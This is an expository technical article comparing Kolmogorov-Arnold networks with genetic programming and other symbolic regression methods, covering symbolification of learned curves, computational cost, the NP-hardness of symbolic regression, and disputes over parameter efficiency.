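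Different functions can fit the same learned curve closely. For example, 200 − 200·cos(0.1y) stays within 0.001 of y² everywhere between −1 and 1. KAN 2.0 therefore ranks candidate functions by simplicity as well as fit. The user can also overrule the ranking, which makes their knowledge part of the method, as it is when a user of genetic programming chooses the function library.

The fourth step gives Alice a strong check, at least on clean data. A wrong name usually leaves an error that no choice of shifts and scales can remove, so a sudden fall to machine precision is good evidence that all three names are right. With noisy measurements, the error can fall only to the noise level, where several sets of names may fit equally well. The earlier steps are also less dependable than the example suggests. Liu and colleagues report that an unlucky random start can leave more nodes than necessary,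 and that on too coarse a grid the network tends to combine several curves where one would be enough.

Before the third step, Alice has a graph of curves but no formula. Because the graph has one middle node, x and y affect the output only through the sum φ₁(x) + φ₂(y). The last curve rises throughout, so any change in x that raises the output at one value of y raises it at every other value. An auditor could already use that fact without knowing that φ₁ is a sine.

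The graph doesn't show how the curve behaves outside the data. Beyond its grid a spline is zero, so only the term w_b·b(x) remains, and that term doesn't follow a sine. Once Alice has identified the curve as a sine, the formula gives sin(πx) for every x. The correct extrapolation therefore comes from her choice of a sine, not from training alone.

Some learned curves match no function in the library. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN on exp(J₀(20x) + y²), where J₀ is a Bessel function, a wavy function common in physics. The network learned the shape of J₀ numerically. A genetic program without J₀ among its building blocks cannot recover this formula.

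Liu and colleagues see such cases as an advantage of KANs over symbolic regression in general, which they call brittle because it either succeeds or fails, with nothing useful in between. That criticism does not fit programs such as PySR, which return the best formula found at each size, and those formulas are often informative when none is exact. But a KAN does let its user see which part of the fit is in doubt and change that part alone.

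### What addition does to products

The nodes of a KAN only add, so it must rewrite every other operation that combines two variables. Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] network on xy, and pruning left two middle nodes. One computed x + y and the other x² + y², and the output edges combined them through the identity

2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²)

For x = 3 and y = 5, this is 64 − 34 = 30, twice the product. The network in KAN 2.0 found another identity, a difference of two squares:

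xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

Here the calculation is (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Both are correct, but a reader will not easily recognize a product in a diagram of six curves.

Division of positive numbers is simpler. The network for x/y needed only one middle node, with logarithms on the way in and an exponential on the way out:

x/y = exp(log x − log y)

The most interesting case is the relativistic rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), with speeds in units of the speed of light. Liu and colleagues first built a KAN for it by hand, with two layers for the product uv, one for the inverse, and two for the final multiplication. Training and pruning gave a network with only two layers. Looking back, they explained this with a trick that physicists already know. The quantity artanh u, called the rapidity, turns the rule into plain addition:

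(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

The paper prints arctan where it should print artanh. For u = v = 0.5, the left side and the version with artanh both equal 0.8, but the version with arctan equals 0.73.

Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity could discover it from such a network. The identity shows why two layers are enough. However, it needs only one middle node, and the smallest network that reached their accuracy target had two, so the trained network may have used a different approximation. One possible reason is that artanh u grows without limit as u approaches 1, which a spline on a finite grid cannot follow.

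Rewriting causes trouble when the constants are slightly off, because terms that should cancel leave a remainder. Liu and colleagues met what looks like this problem in a model of how electrons move through a material. The true boundary between states that spread out and states that stay in one place is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ describe the material. They trained a KAN to tell the two kinds of state apart and allowed only straight lines and parabolas as names. Divided by its coefficient for αE, the result was

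αE + 0.07E² + 0.17α² + 0.03E + 0.04α + 2.14λ − 2.59 = 0

It classified 99.0% of the states correctly. The terms in E² and α² are presumably left over from the squares the network used to build αE. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice might cross out the small terms and round the coefficients, but she has to decide which terms are small. Genetic programming represents αE as a tree of three nodes, with no squares to cancel.

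*KAN 2.0* adds multiplication nodes to represent products directly. A layer first computes sums of curves as before, but it computes two sums for every multiplication node. A second stage, which has no adjustable parameters, multiplies each pair and passes the ordinary sums through unchanged. For xy, training now finds one multiplication node with a straight line on each incoming edge, which translates directly into the product. *SINDy-KANs* (2026), which applies KANs to equations of motion, adds similar nodes, also to make the network simpler and easier to interpret.

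*KAN 2.0* also describes three aids to symbolification. A user can test a trained network for structure, such as whether qvB/m is a product of separate functions of its four variables, and then train a second network with that structure built in. The user can also start from a sparse network, which is closer to the shape of a typical formula, or save the network at any point, try competing simplifications and keep the better one. In a test on the formula for relativistic mass, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), the network used both v/c and 1/√(1 − v²/c²) as inputs. Removing the first left an RMSE of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ and removing the second left 6.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the second was correctly identified as the one to keep.

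Symbolification gives each edge only one named function, so it can miss a curve that is a composition of functions. KAN 2.0 reports this problem with a relativistic particle's kinetic energy, (1 − v²)^(−1/2) − 1, and solves it by guessing that the inner function is a square and fitting the rest with a second, tiny KAN.

### Other ways to use gradients

Equation learner networks (EQL) are the closest relatives of KANs and eight years older. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) builds named functions into the network from the start, whereas a KAN learns curves that are named later. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through fixed units: the identity, sine, cosine, a sigmoid (the bent curve of an ordinary MLP) and the product of two numbers. Once training has driven most weights to zero, the remaining network can be read as a formula. Training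 has three phases. The first quarter has no penalty, because an early one tends to trap weights at zero. An L1 penalty on the weights then removes most of them. For the last twentieth, the program fixes every weight below 0.001 in magnitude at zero and drops the penalty, which would otherwise bias the surviving constants towards zero.

On noisy data from a pendulum, EQL found the exact formula for the scaled angular acceleration, sin(−x₁). Well outside the training range, its typical error was 0.016, compared with 0.364 for an MLP. But gradient descent can settle on the wrong units. For one formula with four variables, nine out of ten runs ended in an approximation that used a cosine and failed outside the training range. Every run found the right formula once cosine was removed, so the larger set of units made the search worse even though it could also express that formula.

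The first EQL could not divide, because a/b and its slope become enormous as b approaches zero. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, added division in the output layer only. Their unit returns a/b when b is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, with a penalty on denominators below the threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks during training, so the unit gradually approaches true division. They also changed how to choose among the formulas from different training runs. With about 40 measurements from outside the training range, the error on those points was a better guide than simplicity.

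Deep symbolic regression (DSR) uses gradients to train a network that writes formulas. A recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time, gives a probability to each possible next symbol. The program draws whole formulas from these probabilities and scores their fit. Gradient descent cannot exchange one symbol for another, but the probabilities change smoothly with the network's weights. DSR adjusts the weights to make high-scoring formulas more likely and then draws again, which is reinforcement learning with the fit as the reward. The usual version of this method maximizes the average score, but *Deep symbolic regression* uses a risk-seeking version that learns only from the best few percent of each batch. The user needs only one good formula, so a network that writes 19 useless formulas for every perfect one is better than a network whose formulas all score 0.5, even though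 its average score is only 0.05. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe a later extension that uses genetic programming to refine the network's formulas.

DSR starts training from scratch on every dataset, while pre-trained transformers do most of their learning beforehand. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, here learns to translate a list of data points into the symbols of a formula. Its training examples come from a program that generates random formulas and samples points from each. Gradient descent adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the formula behind each set of points. For a new dataset, the trained network only has to output a formula, which is fast. NeSymReS, published in 2021, outputs a formula with blanks for the constants, which BFGS then fits. E2E, from 2022, outputs the constants too.

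The weakness of this approach is that the network has learned only from the kinds of data in its training set. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested E2E and two similar systems on the simple formula x², using 100 evenly spaced points. They started from the range on which each system had trained and then shifted the points sideways. The recovery rate fell sharply once the points left that range. Rescaling can bring the data back into range, but it changes the formula the network has to find. If x = m + su, where u is the rescaled variable, then x² becomes m² + 2msu + s²u², which is longer and has constants that depend on where the measurements were taken.

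## How does the cost grow for each method?

Most of the computation in genetic programming goes into scoring candidate formulas, while with a KAN most of it goes into training the network, often several times. For both methods, the amount of computation depends on the number of input variables, the number of rows of data and the length of the formula, but in very different ways.

### Counting the formulas

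Take formulas built only from binary operators, such as + and ×, which combine two values. A tree with n binary operators has n + 1 leaves. If the library has b operators and v leaf symbols (variables and constants), the number of possible trees is

C_n · bⁿ · vⁿ⁺¹,  where C_n = (2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!)

C_n is the Catalan number, which counts the possible shapes of a tree with n operators. Two operators allow two shapes, (x ∘ y) ∘ z and x ∘ (y ∘ z), and ten operators allow 16,796. The other two factors count the ways to fill in the operators and the leaves. The totals below are for a library of four operators.

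| Binary operators in the tree | 3 leaf symbols | 10 leaf symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 864 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 31 million | 43 billion |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²¹ |

A computer that tested a million trees a second would need about a century to test every ten-operator tree built from three leaf symbols, and over 50 million years with ten leaf symbols. These trees have 21 nodes, about as many as the average formula from GESR.

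The count of trees is only a rough guide to difficulty. It leaves out functions of one variable, such as sine, and the work of fitting constants, but it includes many duplicates, such as x + y and y + x. Genetic programming also doesn't need to visit every tree, because a partly correct formula often scores better than a wrong one and the search can build on it.

### What the hardness proof covers

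A problem can have a large search space and still be easy to solve. There are astronomically many routes between two cities, but a computer can find the shortest one quickly. Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that symbolic regression has no fast method that always works, unless P = NP. If P = NP, fast methods would exist for a family of famous problems for which nobody has found one.

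The proof shows that an older problem, unbounded subset sum, is a special case of symbolic regression. In subset sum, the task is to decide whether some given whole numbers can be added up to reach a target, using each as often as you like. With 6, 9 and 20, the answer is yes for 44, which is 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 20, and no for 43. To write this as symbolic regression, take one row of data with inputs x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9 and x₃ = 20 and output 44, and allow only + and the three variables. Every formula is then a sum of inputs, so a formula with zero error exists exactly when the subset sum problem has a solution. A fast method for every symbolic regression problem would therefore solve every unbounded subset sum problem quickly, and unbounded subset sum is NP-complete. Virgolin and Pissis extend the proof to libraries with constants by adding a row in which the inputs and the output are all zero, which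 forces the constant to be zero.

This is a worst-case result, and the cases in the proof are unlike most scientific data. They have one or two rows, no noise and addition as the only operator, and the proof doesn't penalize long formulas. A scientist usually has many rows and wants a short formula. The puzzle is also hard only when its numbers have many digits. If formulas can have at most ten operators and no fitted constants, the number of trees grows only as the eleventh power of the number of leaf symbols. Trying them all then takes polynomial time, though the table shows that this helps little in practice.

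*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) describes the earlier proof as notably limited and offers a second proof. It represents the whole space of formulas as a graph and shows that finding the best formula is equivalent to a known hard problem about trees in graphs. Both proofs concern the worst case, so neither shows how often typical problems are hard.

Both results are about the problem itself, so they apply to every method. Training a KAN and naming its curves one by one takes a predictable amount of time, so unless P = NP, this procedure must miss the best formula on some datasets. The same is true of a genetic program with a time limit.

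### The cost of a genetic programming run

The cost of a run is roughly

candidates × rows × nodes × passes

where a pass is one evaluation of a formula on all the data. Scoring a formula takes one pass, which visits every node once for each row. A run that scores a million candidates with 20 nodes each on 1,000 rows needs 20 billion node evaluations.

Fitting the constants takes many more passes. Each step of the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm needs the matrix J, which records how the predictions respond to each constant. The simplest way to get J is to change one constant at a time and evaluate the formula again, which takes one pass per constant. *Efficient Constant Optimization for Symbolic Regression with GPU-Accelerated Tree-Based Genetic Programming* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses backpropagation, as in neural networks. One forward and one backward pass through the tree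 give all of J, however many constants there are, and a third pass tests the new constants. Ten steps therefore take about 30 passes, which raises the example's total from 20 billion node evaluations to about 600 billion.

The rest of each step takes less time. The time to form JᵀJ grows with the square of the number of constants, and the time to solve for the step grows with the cube, but most trees have few constants. In the populations that Mao and colleagues modeled on real runs, trees had between 1.2 and 6.9 constants on average, and none had more than 14. Solving for the step took 2 to 5% of the time.

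A program can also fit the constants less often. Mao and colleagues found that fitting in every fifth generation recovered almost as many formulas as fitting in every generation. They tested only 18 problems, which is too few to rule out a modest loss.

### What parallel hardware speeds up

Within a generation, each candidate's error can be computed independently, and so can each row's prediction. Both calculations therefore suit a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does thousands of similar calculations at once. However, trees differ in shape and size, which makes them harder to process together. *Enabling Population-Level Parallelism in Tree-Based Genetic Programming for GPU Acceleration* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvoGP, a program that stores every tree in arrays of the same length and pads shorter trees with blanks. EvoGP evaluates many trees at once on small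 datasets, but one at a time on large ones, where a single tree's rows are enough to fill the GPU. It also runs crossover and mutation on the GPU.

At its peak, EvoGP performs more than 10¹¹ node evaluations a second. At that speed, the 20 billion evaluations in the example would take about a fifth of a second. EvoGP ran up to 18 times as fast as the fastest CPU program in the comparison, and up to 304 times as fast as earlier GPU programs.

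EvoGP did not originally fit constants, so Mao and colleagues added a fitting routine that also runs on the GPU. With 1,000 rows, one GPU fitted about 98,000 trees a second, while Operon fitted about 10,000 on a 64-core CPU. The GPU was 12.8 times as fast at 100 rows but only 2.7 times as fast at 10,000, because Operon's fixed overhead per tree matters less with more rows. The GPU routine ran 4.45 times slower when it padded every tree to 128 nodes.

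Mao and colleagues also tested recovery on 18 problems, each with a constant inside a nonlinear function. EvoGP recovered ten of the formulas with fitting and none without it. Leaving out fitting makes the search faster, but on these problems the faster search recovered nothing. The problems were designed to need fitting, so the result doesn't show how much fitting would help on ordinary problems.

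Faster hardware helps an exhaustive search much less. With four operators and three leaf symbols to choose from, going from ten operators in a tree to eleven multiplies the number of trees by 42, so an 18-fold speed-up isn't enough to add even one more operator in the same time.

A better representation can help more. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2025) stores formulas as graphs in which a repeated part appears only once. The function x⁴ + x³ takes five operators as a tree, counting squaring as one. Rewritten as x²(x² + x), it takes four as a tree and three as a graph, because the graph computes x² only once. Small graphs therefore cover more functions than small trees.

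The program UDFS randomly samples graph skeletons, which have no operators filled in. For each skeleton, it tries every combination of operators and fits at most one constant by testing values on a grid. If there are few enough skeletons, it tries them all. With one variable, one constant and three inner operators besides the final one, there are 43,200 skeletons. By the same formula, there are about 1.8 million with four inner operators and 102 million with five. The standard setting uses five and samples at most 200,000 skeletons, or about 0.2% of them. Using more processors shortened the search but could not compensate for this growth.

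UDFS handles longer formulas by adding a new input computed from the existing ones. The formula (x₁x₂² + x₁)/x₂ takes four operators, but with z = x₁/x₂ it becomes x₁x₂ + z, which takes two. The program tries many candidates for z and keeps the one that most improves a polynomial fit. On ten small one-variable problems, this cut the average time from 389 seconds to 26. An earlier exhaustive program, Exhaustive Symbolic Regression, took 1,294 seconds.

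### Computing time and energy in large comparisons

Comparing many methods takes a lot of computing time. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) introduced SRBench, the field's main benchmark, and compared 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 standard machine learning methods on 252 problems. The computing budget was 1,290,000 core hours for one part of the study and 436,800 for the other, about 1.7 million in total, or 197 years on a single processor core.

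The 2025 version by Aldeia and colleagues is much smaller, with 25 methods run 30 times each on 24 datasets. Each run could use one core for up to six hours to choose the method's settings and one more hour for the final search. They put the total at 1 year, 43 weeks and 5 days of single-core time, roughly a hundredth of the 2021 budget. That averages about 54 minutes per run, far below the seven hours allowed, so either many runs stopped early or the total leaves out the time spent choosing settings.

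Aldeia and colleagues also estimated energy use with eco2AI, a tool that monitors processor and memory activity. The two methods that used the most energy were written in Python, which is usually slower than C++. Operon is written in C++ but used the third most energy because it tunes its own settings during the run. Methods that ran on GPUs, such as E2E and NeSymReS, used about as much energy as the others.

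These estimates are a weak guide to how much computation each approach needs. They cover only the final search, so they leave out the transformers' pre-training. They also depend on the programming language and on each program's stopping rule. None of the 25 methods was a KAN.

Benchmarks waste some computing time because programs usually keep searching after they have found the answer. Martinek (2025), in *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, compared the best formulas so far with a list of accepted answers about every 15 seconds and stopped the run when one matched. This saved 41% of the computing time for SymbolicRegression.jl, the search engine behind PySR, and 63% for TiSR. A scientist with a new dataset has no such list, and noisy measurements rarely show clearly when to stop.

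### The cost of training a KAN

The cost of a KAN depends mainly on its number of edges, because each edge has its own curve to evaluate. Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *PowerMLP*, counted the floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions, multiplications and so on, that one prediction takes. For a spline of degree k on a grid of G intervals, each edge needs

9kG + 13.5k² + 2G − 2.5k + 3

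operations, plus a few for the fixed function b(x). A cubic spline on three intervals takes 204. A connection in a simple MLP takes two, one multiplication and one addition. For a whole network, Qiu and colleagues give 564 FLOPs for a [2, 1, 1] KAN with 24 parameters, and 36 for an MLP with 25. (Their formula gives slightly more for the KAN, 612.) A comparison at equal parameter counts therefore allows the KAN about 16 times as much computation.

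Grid extension adds computation. By the same formula, an edge takes about 1,570 operations on a grid of 50 intervals and 29,000 on a grid of 1,000. Most of these operations are avoidable, because only four of a cubic spline's basis functions are nonzero at any point. A program that computed only those four would barely slow down on a finer grid.

KANs are also slow to train. Liu and colleagues said that they usually train ten times slower than MLPs with the same number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues measured a larger gap. On five small function-fitting tasks, a KAN with about 25 parameters took 18 to 35 seconds, while a similar MLP took about half a second. Across all eight tasks, the KAN was 30 to 110 times slower. However, Qiu and colleagues were promoting a faster alternative and used the standard KAN program, which isn't written for speed. The gap in FLOPs is only about 16-fold, so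 much of the difference probably comes from the software.

Chen, García-Selfa and Quesada Barriuso (2026), in *Scalability Analysis of Distributed Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Training on High-Performance Computing Systems*, describe MatrixKAN, which computes splines through matrix multiplication. It runs up to about 40 times faster than the standard program for splines of high degree, but the gain for the usual cubic splines should be smaller.

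Chen and colleagues measured how much extra GPUs speed up training, using the standard program to train KANs with one middle layer on 100,000 noisy samples of x² + y². Training took 901 seconds on one GPU and 151 seconds on eight, a 5.97-fold speed-up, or 74.7% of the ideal eightfold gain. Much of the loss came with the second GPU, when efficiency fell to 80%. Communication between the GPUs took between 1.3% and 6.1% of each step. They attribute the losses to distributed training in general rather than to splines, but they did not train an MLP for comparison.

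In a separate test, increasing the width of the middle layer from 32 nodes to 256 raised the training time 7.08-fold, while the training error fell only from 0.100 to 0.080. These figures come from one training run per configuration on a single easy function, so small differences between them mean little. Fifteen minutes on a powerful GPU is a long time for x² + y², which genetic programming could find as a tree of seven nodes. The extra GPUs are useful for large datasets, but the small networks that people turn into formulas seldom need them.

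A user rarely knows the right shape for the network, so one training run is seldom enough. Trying five depths, two strengths of the sparsity penalty and three random starts takes 30 training runs, or 15 minutes at 30 seconds each. The real time would be longer, because deeper networks have more edges. With two inputs and five nodes in each middle layer, the smallest network has 15 edges, and each extra layer adds 25. Running the search on several grids multiplies the total again.

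### The cost of naming the curves

Symbolification could in principle require the most computation of any step, because m candidate functions can be assigned to E edges in m^E ways. With a library of 20 functions, there are 8,000 combinations for a pruned network of three edges and about 3 × 10¹⁹ for an unpruned network of 15.

In practice, the program chooses a function for each edge separately. This takes only m × E fits, or 60 for three edges and 300 for 15. If each fit tries 100 inner scales with 100 shifts on three successively finer grids, it takes 30,000 linear regressions. On 1,000 rows, 300 fits would evaluate the candidate functions about nine billion times, which a GPU can do in seconds or minutes.

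Genetic programming scores only the output of a whole formula, so a correct branch may go unnoticed if the rest of the tree is wrong. A trained KAN provides a separate target for each curve, so the work of naming the curves grows in proportion to the number of edges.

The shortcut is less reliable when several functions fit a curve almost equally well. The function that best fits one edge may not belong to the best formula, and the only way to be sure is to retrain the network for each combination. With two plausible functions per edge, that takes 8 retrainings for three edges and 32,768 for 15. Pruning therefore saves far more work at this stage than a faster fitting routine would.

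### Many inputs, many rows and long formulas

Adding input variables increases computation less for a KAN than for genetic programming. A KAN of the theorem's shape, with n inputs and 2n + 1 middle nodes, has (n + 1)(2n + 1) edges. Going from three inputs to ten raises this from 28 edges to 231, about eightfold. The same change multiplies the number of ten-operator trees by more than 500,000, if every leaf symbol is an input. Genetic programming doesn't search all those trees, but a random edit becomes less likely to pick the right variable. In a KAN, every training step adjusts the curves for all the inputs. After training, a user could pass only the inputs with high attribution scores to a genetic program.

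This advantage depends on having enough data. On a three-interval grid, the ten-input network has 1,848 parameters, so it could easily overfit a dataset with fewer rows than that. Genetic programming needs much less data. The datasets that Aldeia and colleagues use include one for Kepler's law of planetary motion with six rows and one for Bode's law of planetary distances with eight. A single edge function on a three-interval grid has eight parameters, so a KAN would be unlikely to work on either dataset unless its user simplified the curves first.

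When there are many rows, the running time of both methods grows roughly in proportion to their number, because each pass visits every row. But fitting a formula with five constants doesn't require a million rows, unless the data are very noisy or the formula matters most in a rare part of the range. A random sample of a few thousand rows is often enough for the search, and the user can check the best formulas on the rest.

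Long formulas are hard for both methods. In genetic programming, each extra operator multiplies the number of possible trees, and recovery falls as formulas get longer. A KAN usually needs more nodes or layers for a longer formula, but its computing time grows only about as fast as the number of edges. The harder part is getting a large network to become sparse, with curves that someone can name. More computing time doesn't guarantee that, and a failed attempt usually means training again from a new random start.

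## Do KANs need fewer parameters?

A curve on a KAN's edge takes far more computation than a weight in an MLP, so a KAN must use fewer curves than an MLP has weights to keep computation similar. Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that KANs can do this and also need fewer parameters in total, citing a theorem and several experiments. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that the function already has many of the properties that make it easy to fit. Later comparisons have found a smaller advantage, mainly on smooth mathematical formulas.

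### What the theorem promises

Suppose that some KAN represents a function exactly, and that every edge function in it is smooth, meaning that it has k + 1 continuous derivatives. Now replace each edge function with a spline of degree k on a grid of G intervals. Liu and colleagues proved that well-chosen splines satisfy

largest error ≤ C · G^−(k+1)

where C depends on the function and its representation but not on G. For the usual cubic splines k is 3, so doubling the number of intervals cuts the bound 16-fold. In a network of fixed shape, the number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to G, so the error should also fall as the fourth power of the parameter count.

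The proof replaces the curves one layer at a time. Each curve has only one input, so each replacement adds an error of order G^−(k+1), and the errors of the layers add up. The exponent therefore doesn't depend on the number of variables. If a method instead lays a single grid over all d inputs, with cubic pieces and N parameters, its error falls only as N^−(4/d). With 100 inputs the exponent is 0.04, so halving the error takes 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as many parameters. This is the curse of dimensionality, which Liu and colleagues said KANs could beat.

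The premise assumes a lot, because the curves in Kolmogorov's theorem are usually rough. Schmidt-Hieber (2020) notes in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* that the outer function can vary wildly even when the function it represents is smooth. A smooth representation may still exist, but someone with a new dataset can't check this beforehand.

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks: Curse of Dimensionality and Structural Bias*, worked out what happens without the premise. They considered all functions of d variables whose derivatives up to order n stay between −1 and 1, and asked how many parameters a spline KAN needs to approximate every one of them to within an error ε. Below some threshold ε₀, the answer is at least

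constant × (ε₀/ε)^(d/4n)

If n = 2 and the error is a tenth of the threshold, every eight extra inputs multiply the minimum number of parameters by ten.

The proof places a small bump, pointing up or down, at each point of a grid in d dimensions. A network that can approximate every such function must be able to produce every pattern of ups and downs, and a known bound limits how many patterns a network with a given number of parameters can produce. The bound is for MLPs, but it also applies to spline KANs because any spline KAN can be rewritten exactly as an MLP with the activation function max(0, x)ᵏ. The result covers KANs of any depth, but not the version with the extra term w_b·b(x). It gives a rate of growth, so it doesn't help in choosing the size of a particular network.

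None of this contradicts Liu and colleagues, who acknowledged that no method can overcome the curse of dimensionality on such a broad class of functions. Hou and colleagues write that the claims about the curse lack a rigorous foundation. Their criticism applies to the broader idea that KANs escape the curse in general, but not to the theorem, which has a proof.

MLPs can also escape the curse of dimensionality on easy functions. Ni and colleagues cite results from 2016 and 2017 on functions built as a tree of two-input functions. An MLP whose connections match the tree has an error that falls as N^−(n/2), whatever the number of variables. For n = 4 the exponent is 2, compared with 4 for a cubic KAN, but the KAN result rests on a stricter assumption, that addition is the only operation that may combine two variables.

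The constant C can also be large. A cubic spline's error depends on the curve's fourth derivative, so going from sin(πx) to sin(10πx) multiplies C by 10,000, and the grid must be ten times finer to keep the same error. C can grow with the number of inputs, because the errors of many curves may add up at a node. Liu and colleagues left the study of this dependence to future work.

### The toy fits

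Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on five formulas with known smooth representations, including the running example and a function of 100 variables,

exp( (1/100) Σ sin²(πxᵢ/2) )

Each KAN had a suitable shape chosen in advance, and its grid was refined from 3 to 1,000 points. The KANs' errors fell at close to the predicted fourth-power rate, while the MLPs' errors fell slowly and then levelled off. The gap was largest for the function of 100 variables. That function is also an easy test of C, because the average of the 100 curves has an error no larger than that of the worst single curve.

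Even on these formulas, the match with theory was imperfect. On the running example, the RMSE of a [2, 1, 1] KAN fell roughly as G⁻³ instead of G⁻⁴. A few points had much larger errors than the rest, which Liu and colleagues attributed to effects at the edges of the range. *FI-KAN* (2026) later found an even slower decline when it refined an ordinary KAN from 3 to 20 intervals on a smooth target made of an exponential and a sine. The mean squared error fell as the parameter count to the power −3.21, so its square root, the RMSE, fell as the parameter count to the power of only about −1.6.

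Ni and colleagues revisited four of the five formulas. They built spline KANs directly from the known decompositions and converted them into MLPs with the fixed curve max(0, x)³, which had essentially the same test errors. So an MLP of the right kind can represent these functions just as accurately, and the gap in the original plots must come from training, the choice of fixed curve or how parameters were counted.

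The parameter comparison in such conversions depends heavily on what is counted. Noorizadegan and colleagues report that rewriting a KAN of width W and depth L as an MLP takes on the order of G²W⁴L parameters, against GW²L for the KAN, and they call this a sign of the KAN's efficiency. With G = 10 and W = 5, that is 62,500 per layer against 250. But most of the weights in the MLP are zero. Qiu and colleagues counted only nonzero parameters and found that a KAN can be converted, with no change in that number, into a network they designed, which adds the fixed function b(x) to an MLP.

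### What counts as a parameter?

Studies also disagree about the size of an ordinary KAN. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, give the number of parameters in one KAN layer as

(inputs × outputs) × (G + K + 3) + outputs

where K is the degree of the spline. Each edge has G + K spline coefficients and three further parameters, and each output node has an added constant. For an MLP layer the number is inputs × outputs + outputs.

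A [2, 5, 1] KAN with G = K = 3 has 10 × 9 + 5 = 95 parameters in the first layer and 5 × 9 + 1 = 46 in the second, or 141 in total. An MLP of the same shape has 21. The next table applies four published rules for counting parameters to this KAN and to the [17, 1, 14] network from the knot experiment below, both with cubic splines on three intervals.

| Rule | Parameters per edge | [2, 5, 1] | [17, 1, 14] |
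|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, rough rule | G | 45 | 93 |
| Ni and colleagues | G + K | 90 | 186 |
| Qiu and colleagues | G + K + 2 | 120 | 248 |
| Yu and colleagues | G + K + 3, plus one per output node | 141 | 294 |
| *MLP of the same shape* | *1, plus one per output node* | *21* | *46* |

One paper can therefore report three times as many parameters as another for the same KAN. The rough rule is reasonable for grids with hundreds of intervals, where the terms it omits hardly matter, but not for the coarse grids that most small KANs use.

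### Poisson's equation, knots and Feynman's formulas

The most striking figures in the 2024 paper come from two experiments. In one, Liu and colleagues used networks to solve a Poisson equation, which specifies how a surface curves at each point of a square. They trained each network to satisfy the equation at 10,000 points inside the square and to be zero at 800 points on its edge. A two-layer KAN of width 10 reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷ with about 10² parameters, while a four-layer MLP of width 100 reached 10⁻⁵ with about 10⁴.

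That makes the KAN 100 times smaller and its mean squared error 100 times lower, though its RMSE is only ten times lower. The parameter counts are rounded to powers of ten. The KAN has 30 edges, and so at least 180 spline coefficients on the coarsest grid, while an MLP of that shape has about 20,600 parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison might be unfair to the MLP because the correct solution, sin(πx)·sin(πy²), is a short formula made of one-variable curves.

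The other experiment concerned knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by numbers called invariants, which stay the same however someone deforms the knot. DeepMind had trained an MLP to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. The MLP had four layers of width 300, about 300,000 parameters, and was right 78% of the time. Liu and colleagues trained a [17, 1, 14] KAN for the same task. It had about 200 parameters and was right 81.6% of the time.

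Soon after the paper appeared, a group at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with only 60 parameters reaches 80% accuracy. Liu and colleagues added this result to their paper, noting that it was public but unpublished. The KAN is 1.6 points more accurate than the small MLP but has three to five times as many parameters, depending on the counting rule. DeepMind's network was much larger than the problem required, so comparing the KAN with it is weak evidence that KANs need fewer parameters. The Poisson result has the same weakness, because nobody showed that the MLP needed its 20,600 parameters.

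Liu and colleagues' results on textbook physics are less dramatic. They fitted 27 formulas from the Feynman dataset, a collection of equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and concluded that KANs and MLPs did about equally well on average. The best pruned KAN had a lower error than the best MLP on 15 formulas and a higher one on 12. These MLPs had a width of 5 and at most six layers, so the largest one for a two-variable formula had 141 parameters, the same as a [2, 5, 1] KAN on a three-interval grid.

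Liu and colleagues suggested that the Feynman formulas are too simple to show a difference, since most are smooth or steadily rising or falling. On 15 special functions of two variables, such as Bessel functions, the best KAN always had a lower error than the best MLP, typically by a factor of about five. Many of these functions oscillate, and a spline on a fine grid can follow an oscillation that a small MLP has to assemble from many fixed curves, so their explanation is plausible.

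### Comparisons at equal size

Yu and colleagues ran what they called a fairer comparison. They trained many KANs and MLPs of different sizes on each task and plotted the best result at each parameter count and at each number of FLOPs. Networks with the same number of parameters take the same space to store, and networks with the same number of FLOPs need the same amount of computation per prediction.

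The two designs can lead to very different answers, because an edge of a small KAN takes about a hundred times as many FLOPs as a connection in an MLP. A [2, 5, 1] KAN with 141 parameters uses about as many FLOPs as an MLP with one middle layer of 510 nodes and more than 2,000 parameters.

Eight of the tasks were special functions from the 2024 paper. At equal parameter counts, KANs had the lower error on seven of the eight. At equal FLOPs, KANs had the lower error on two, MLPs had the lower error on one, and the two were about level on the other five. On most other kinds of data, MLPs did better in both comparisons. They did better on six of eight general machine learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets.

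Yu and colleagues then replaced the fixed curves at the MLPs' nodes with learned splines. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight formula tasks, which suggests that the KANs' advantage on formulas comes mainly from the splines and not from putting a separate curve on every edge. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes* (2024) supports this. MLPs in which each node learned its own curve were much more accurate than ordinary ones with only a few more parameters, especially when trained on about a hundred examples.

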